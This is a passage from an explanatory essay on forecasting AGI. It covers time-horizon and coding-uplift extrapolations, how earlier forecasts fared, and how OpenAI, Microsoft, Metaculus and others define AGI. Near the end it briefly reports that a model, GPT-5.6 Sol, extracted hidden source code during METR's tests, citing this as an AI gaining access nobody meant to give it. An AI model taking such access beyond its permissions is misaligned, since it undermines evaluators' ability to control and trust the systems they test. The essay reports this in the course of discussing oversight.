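where *E*<sub>½</sub> is the level at which AI can do half the tasks, and *v* sets how quickly the share rises. Kwa guesses that 1/*v* is between 1.5 and 4.2. Going from 50% to 99% would then take between about 1,000 and 240 million times as much effective compute. At the rates he assumes for early 2026, computing power grows 2.6-fold a year and algorithms become five times as efficient, so effective compute grows 13-fold. The two ends of the range are therefore only about 2.7 and 7.5 years away, before counting any speed-up from automation or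 later slowdown in computing power. His simulations include both effects and have a median of 2032.

As in the table, errors in the inputs change the result little, but only if rapid exponential growth continues. Kwa calls his inputs educated guesses and puts little weight on the exact date. He also sees no good way to test the model against past data, because AI automated very little AI research before 2025.

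### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have extended trends in computing power to predict human-level AI for decades. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that supercomputers would reach it by 2010, and in 1999 he moved his forecast to 2040. Since 1999 Ray Kurzweil has predicted 2029, and since 2001 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has given even odds of human-level AI by 2028. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, which estimated how much computation it would take to train something like a human brain, had a median forecast of 2050. The AI Futures Project thinks this method has a surprisingly good record. That seems premature, because only Moravec's first date has passed, and it was wrong. Kurzweil's and Legg's forecasts look better than they did ten years ago, but that judgment relies on current views of when AGI will arrive.

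Forecasts of the measures themselves are easier to check. On METR's newer tasks, GPT-5 had a horizon of 214 minutes in August 2025. METR's original trend, which doubles every seven months, would give about 6.5 hours for February 2026, and doubling every four months would give about 10 hours. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours. Horizons kept growing quickly, as the original trend predicted, but the trend was too slow. So was the two-part model of Ge and colleagues, which follows it closely over this period. The people who extended early ARC-AGI-2 scores also predicted too little progress, including the one who counted doublings.

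AI 2027 erred in the other direction. Its time-horizon model, with median settings and faster-than-exponential growth, predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027. That milestone is somewhat stronger than the automated coder. The group's December 2025 model put it in December 2031. Only 0.6 years of the change came from horizons at 80% reliability growing more slowly than predicted. Most of the rest came from the forecasters' corrections to their modelling, such as allowing for software improvements getting harder to find. They also found a bug that had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before reaching the milestone.

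The group grades the AI 2027 scenario by comparing the pace of real events with the pace in the story. In April 2026, it estimated that real events were moving at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. Its later estimate was 70% to 90%, depending on the choice of measures and how they are averaged. The scenario did well on the automation of coding in early 2026 but badly on China, where the government had not merged the country's AI projects as predicted. The forecasters are grading their own scenario. Because the grades measure the pace of events so far, they can't show whether the scenario is right about what happens when AI can do all the coding.

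### Does the arrival value mean anything?

A reliable trend can still be useless for predicting the event people care about. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes this objection using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Perplexity falls along a smooth line, but nobody knows which value corresponds to a given skill at chess until they run the model. Nobody knows where on the line the dangerous abilities lie either, so extending it can predict when models will reach a given perplexity, but not when they will have those abilities.

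The same problem affects time horizons. METR asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI could replace a person on a three-year project, with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it could do the whole job alone. METR's tasks can't settle this because they are all solo work. Horizons also vary between kinds of task, even within programming. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, on programming tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, AI will have horizons of years to decades at 50% reliability, but only hours or days at 90%. Measured on those tasks alone, AI would pass Kokotajlo's one-year mark at 50% reliability, but companies might still need all their engineers.

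The AI Futures Project's first reply, in *Beyond The Last Horizon*, is that a straight line is only the starting point for a forecast. The group likes straight lines but considers its method a little more sophisticated than extending them. It also limits how far it trusts a trend by assuming that the trend will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. METR's trend began in 2019, so this rule would support it until about 2033. That covers every date in the four-month column of the table but not the last one in the seven-month column. The group thinks forecasts from trends have a better record than intuition alone, but it still uses intuition to adjust them.

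The forecasters' later reply, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), concedes much of the objection. They don't know which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate **coding uplift**, how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. In a simplified version, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is 2 today, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

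This arrival value is much easier to defend, because it describes the work that the automated coder is supposed to do. Raising it to 32, the median in the full model, delays the date by less than four months. But much of the uncertainty is now in the estimate of today's uplift. The same calculation gives 44 months if today's uplift is only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible figure, and 13 months if it is 4, as Anthropic's employees reported in a survey.

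The group also extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, and all three methods give similar dates for the automated coder. Kokotajlo finds this agreement encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than similar dates from three separate groups would be, because the same few people chose the inputs for each method. AI Futures Project acknowledges that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing, and Lifland had seen results from the simplified uplift model before he settled on his inputs for it.

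The group also forecasts AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but even a well-chosen arrival value for coding is little evidence about when that will happen. The group describes its step from AI research to general ability as very rough. Someone who thinks human level is a profile of abilities would want a separate trend and arrival value for each one. Long-term memory has no trend to extend, because its two scores are both zero. Ruthenis would not count any horizon or uplift as arrival, because an AI might be able to reach it with stored routines alone.

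## Where people draw the line for AGI, and whether crossing it matters

A forecaster who is unsure which value should count as the arrival of AGI can try several and report a range of dates. But a contract whose terms change when AGI arrives needs a yes or no, as does a forecasting question that someone must resolve. The people who write them have to draw a line, even if ability varies by degrees.

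### Words without exact borders

Philosophers call words like "tall" vague because they have clear cases but no apparent exact border. A man of 200 cm is tall and a man of 150 cm isn't, but what about a man of 178 cm? Some philosophers think there is an exact border that nobody can know, while others think it is neither true nor false that he is tall. Hardly anyone concludes that "tall" is meaningless. "AGI" has clear cases too. GPT-2 plainly wasn't AGI, and a system that did every job better than every person would be AGI by most definitions.

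When something practical depends on height, people draw a line, as a funfair does when it admits only children over 120 cm. This works because anyone can check it with a tape measure. A line for AGI is harder to draw because, if human level is a profile of abilities, people also have to agree on how much each ability counts. If Ruthenis and Deutsch are right, though, general intelligence has an exact border, which companies and forecasters don't try to follow when they draw their lines.

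### A charter and a contract

OpenAI's charter sets the line for AGI at outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work". In it, OpenAI also promises to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares its values, cares about safety and comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", so the company might have to act on a forecast, well before anyone crosses the line. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, reports that the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 don't mention stepping aside, and refer instead to society coming to terms with "each successive level of AI capability". The charter, including the promise, was still on OpenAI's website in August. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines AGI as "AI systems that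 are generally smarter than humans", which doesn't mention work.

The charter's wording was too loose for a contract with billions of dollars at stake. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) follows the attempts to replace it. For years, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft said that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. According to documents that The Information reported on in December 2024, a 2023 agreement added a financial test. OpenAI would achieve AGI when it had systems that could generate the maximum profits it owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder describes this test as an addition to the requirement that the systems outperform humans at most commercially valuable work.

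Profit depends on prices and competition as well as ability. If rivals sold equally good models cheaply, OpenAI might never earn $100 billion, however capable its systems became. The clause also referred to profits that the systems *could* generate, so someone would still have had to judge how much that was.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). If the panel confirmed the claim, Microsoft would lose its share of OpenAI's revenue, its exclusive rights, and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, though that access would expire in 2030 anyway. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032 whatever the panel decided. A declaration would therefore have benefited OpenAI at Microsoft's expense, which explains why they wanted a panel. The announcement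 did not give the panel a definition of AGI to apply.

Six months later they changed the terms again. Under the agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, its payments to Microsoft run until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total, and Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence until 2032. The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison and The Verge both conclude that the AGI clause no longer applies. They are probably right, although only two months earlier the companies had said that their definition of AGI and the process for confirming it were unchanged. The two parties with the most money at stake in where the line was drawn seem to have preferred calendar dates and a cap on payments.

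### The lines that forecasters use

Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, has two long-running questions about when AGI will arrive. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked the easier one. Its early wording, which survives in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, required a single program to do four things:

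- convince well-informed judges in conversation that it is human;
- score 90% on a test like WinoGrande;
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam;
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

Metaculus's criteria for AGI originally required that the program's training data include fewer than ten SAT exams. A model trained on ordinary web text has presumably read far more than that, so it could have failed on this requirement alone. Although Metaculus has since changed the wording, any list this specific will include details that can affect when a program qualifies but have little to do with intelligence.

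The harder question is when the first "general" AI system will be devised. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* preserves most of the wording from March 2026. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to expose it. It must also control a robot well enough to build a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from the instructions, and average 90% on a broad set of exam questions. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a prediction market, adds a fourth condition, 90% accuracy at the first attempt on programming problems like those in job interviews. It also has an older rule requiring at least 75% in every exam subject. By March 2026 only the average counted, so a strong subject could make up for a weak one.

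Physical tests like the Ferrari test have a long history. According to Scientific American, Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, predicted in 1970 that machines would soon "grease a car" and "play office politics".

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets a line with no physical requirement, but it is otherwise much stricter. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Institute's panel includes AI experts and superforecasters, people with very good forecasting records. The Institute asked panellists how likely it is that more than half of them will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and in which year this is likely to happen.

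They are therefore predicting one another's opinions. This guarantees that the question will have an answer, but makes the answers easy to misread. A commenter under Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* thanks the Institute for correcting a misreading of this sort in its report of an earlier question. Even the AGI question has two versions, because a footnote says the system must beat "top human performance" at the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, a higher standard than the 90th percentile.

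| Line | Forecasters | Date of forecast | Median arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Metaculus | October 2025 | 17 October 2027 |
| Weakly general AI | Metaculus | October 2026 | 3 September 2027 |
| First general AI | Metaculus | October 2025 | June 2033 |
| First general AI | Metaculus | March 2026 | September 2032 |
| First general AI | Metaculus | October 2026 | 8 November 2030 |
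| Panel agrees that AGI exists | Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | 2047 |
| Panel agrees that AGI exists | AI experts | April–May 2026 | 2050 |

The last two rows assume that the panel does agree before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely. Without that assumption, the experts' median comes later, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 62.5% = 50%). That would be in about 2057, since the experts gave conditional chances of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. This figure is rough because it combines medians from separate questions.

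On 26 October 2026, the Metaculus median was ten months away for weakly general AI and four years away for general AI. The choice of definition could therefore decide whether OpenAI's promise applied, since only the first date met the charter's two-year condition. The likely winner would also have to be a single safety-conscious rival. Metaculus users expected superintelligence about 28 months after weakly general AI, or around January 2030, which is before the median for general AI. Medians from different groups of people needn't add up, but forecasters may also think that superintelligence could exist before a robot can build the Ferrari that the general AI question requires.

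The choice of definition could account for a much larger gap. Suppose AI overtakes people in one occupation after another at a steady pace from 2026 to 2050, and all occupations have equal economic value. AI would then meet OpenAI's standard of "most" in 2038 and the Institute's standard of "every" in 2050. Two forecasters who agreed on this whole timeline but used different definitions would give dates for AGI twelve years apart.

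But the wording doesn't explain the whole difference between 2027 and 2050, because the Institute's panel also expected slower progress than some other forecasters do. Its median forecast for the best 80% time horizon was 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and 8 hours by 2030. METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey had closed. If the time horizon doubled every four months, it would go from 3.1 hours to 8 in less than six months.

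### "AGI is not a milestone"

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan think none of these lines marks a change worth planning for. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, they contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had a real milestone because the explosion was unmistakable and affected the war immediately. They don't expect AGI to be unmistakable or to have immediate effects.

They argue that a technology changes the economy only as people adopt it. Companies have to build products, retrain staff and reorganise work, and governments have to settle the rules. This took decades with electricity, computers and the internet. Even in the Industrial Revolution, growth averaged under 3% a year and was remarkable for how long it lasted. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) summarises their view as being that AI's effects will depend on long-term diffusion rather than sudden breakthroughs.

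They also consider OpenAI's line a category error, because it describes the state of the world and not a property of an AI system. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people. The line also moves as automated work gets cheaper and people shift to other tasks. Suppose AI outperforms people at tasks that make up 60% of the economy's value, and competition then cuts the price of those tasks to a tenth. If nothing else changes, their share falls to 13% (6 out of 46), and AI drops back below the line without losing any ability.

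On risk, Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish capability, which is a property of the system, from power, which is how much people allow the system to affect. They see no level of capability at which control becomes impossible, because people can keep withholding power. They expect businesses to have strong reasons to supervise AI, with regulation to back this up where necessary.

The economic argument is a good reason not to expect the world to change in the week that a model passes a test. It doesn't show that passing the test is unimportant, because the effects could still arrive over twenty years. How long adoption takes is also an open question. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic has grown very fast, but in July 2026 it was only about a thousandth of the world's output. The few Metaculus users who have answered such questions expect a much quicker effect. They predict that five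 years after AGI, the world economy will be growing by 7.4% a year, more than double its recent rate (35 forecasters), and only 40% of the working-age US population will have jobs, compared with about 60% now (28 forecasters).

The argument about power seems weaker to the extent that capable systems can get access nobody meant to give them. GPT-5.6 Sol did this on a small scale when it extracted hidden source code during METR's tests. People still decide how much to connect a system to, but they have to be more careful with more capable systems.

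### Lines that tell someone what to do

One reply to Kapoor and Narayanan is that some thresholds matter even if AGI doesn't. The usual example is AI that can automate AI research, because each improvement might then speed up the next. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that research can speed up without limit, since collecting data and running experiments take time. But they admit that they could be wrong, that the effects might then include sudden changes, and that early warning systems are important. They add that definitions of AGI don't capture this danger, because either AGI or self-improvement could arrive long before the other.

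That seems right, since an AI system could make algorithms much more efficient and still be useless at assembling a model car. The AI Futures Project's "automated coder", which Kokotajlo expects in mid-2028, is a better line for this purpose because it refers to the work that drives the feedback. But in Burtsev's model the speed of human review matters too, so this line isn't purely about capability either.

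OpenAI's 2026 principles, as Desmarais reports them, also allow for lines drawn at specific abilities. The company expects that it may need to work with governments to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further", and one of its concerns is models that could create new pathogens. A laboratory that finds such an ability in a model knows what it has to guard against, which it wouldn't know if it were told only that the model is an AGI.

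### Claims that AGI has arrived

Some people have begun to say that AI has already crossed the line. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen said that if you know AGI when you see it, he had seen it. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, called the model a "jagged AGI". They were reacting mainly to o3's ability to search the web and use other software while working through a problem.

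Kapoor and Narayanan replied that calling o3 AGI wasn't crazy, but it "says more about AGI than o3". They imagined a much better system of the same design that would be superhuman at chess because it would download a chess engine. It might satisfy several definitions of AGI, but it still couldn't learn a new skill from experience unless its developers retrained it. They suspect people disagree about such systems because they have different kinds of work in mind, and the gap between a good demonstration and a useful product varies greatly between kinds of work.

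GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 strengthened the claim in September 2026, although ARC Prize didn't call the model AGI. On 26 October, over seven weeks after Astra's release began, Metaculus still listed both its questions as open, but the lower end of its range for weakly general AI, 23 September, had already passed. The question takes its date from the first public description of a qualifying system, so some forecasters presumably thought such a system might already exist but hadn't yet been shown to meet all the criteria.

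Kapoor and Narayanan expected companies to have enormous incentives to declare AGI, since doing so would help them attract customers and staff and justify their valuations. OpenAI did not declare GPT-5 to be AGI, and a Metaculus question on whether it would do so within 30 days resolved "no". Under OpenAI's old contract with Microsoft, a declaration might have started a dispute. If the contract's AGI clause is gone, OpenAI will risk less by making a declaration, and outsiders will have less reason to treat it as more than marketing.

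People can find out what they disagree about by stating their positions without the word "AGI". If Cowen and his critics did this for o3, they would probably find little disagreement left. They could agree that it searched the web well and couldn't learn on the job, and would then be arguing about whether to call such a system AGI. Whether an AGI must have a body, remember what happened last week, or be able to do "every" occupation rather than "most" is also a matter of definition.

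Other disagreements would remain even if people stopped using the term AGI. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI adoption to take decades, while Metaculus users expect large effects within five years of AGI. Growth and employment figures will eventually show who was closer. Researchers can also measure whether AI's contributions to AI research are starting to compound, though today's estimates are poor.

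The threshold view doesn't fully fit either side. Ruthenis and Deutsch think "general intelligence" names something real whose nature people can discover. Similarly, people once called whales fish, until discoveries about anatomy showed that they are mammals. If Ruthenis and Deutsch are right, an expert panel could apply its agreed criteria perfectly and still be wrong about whether a system has general intelligence.
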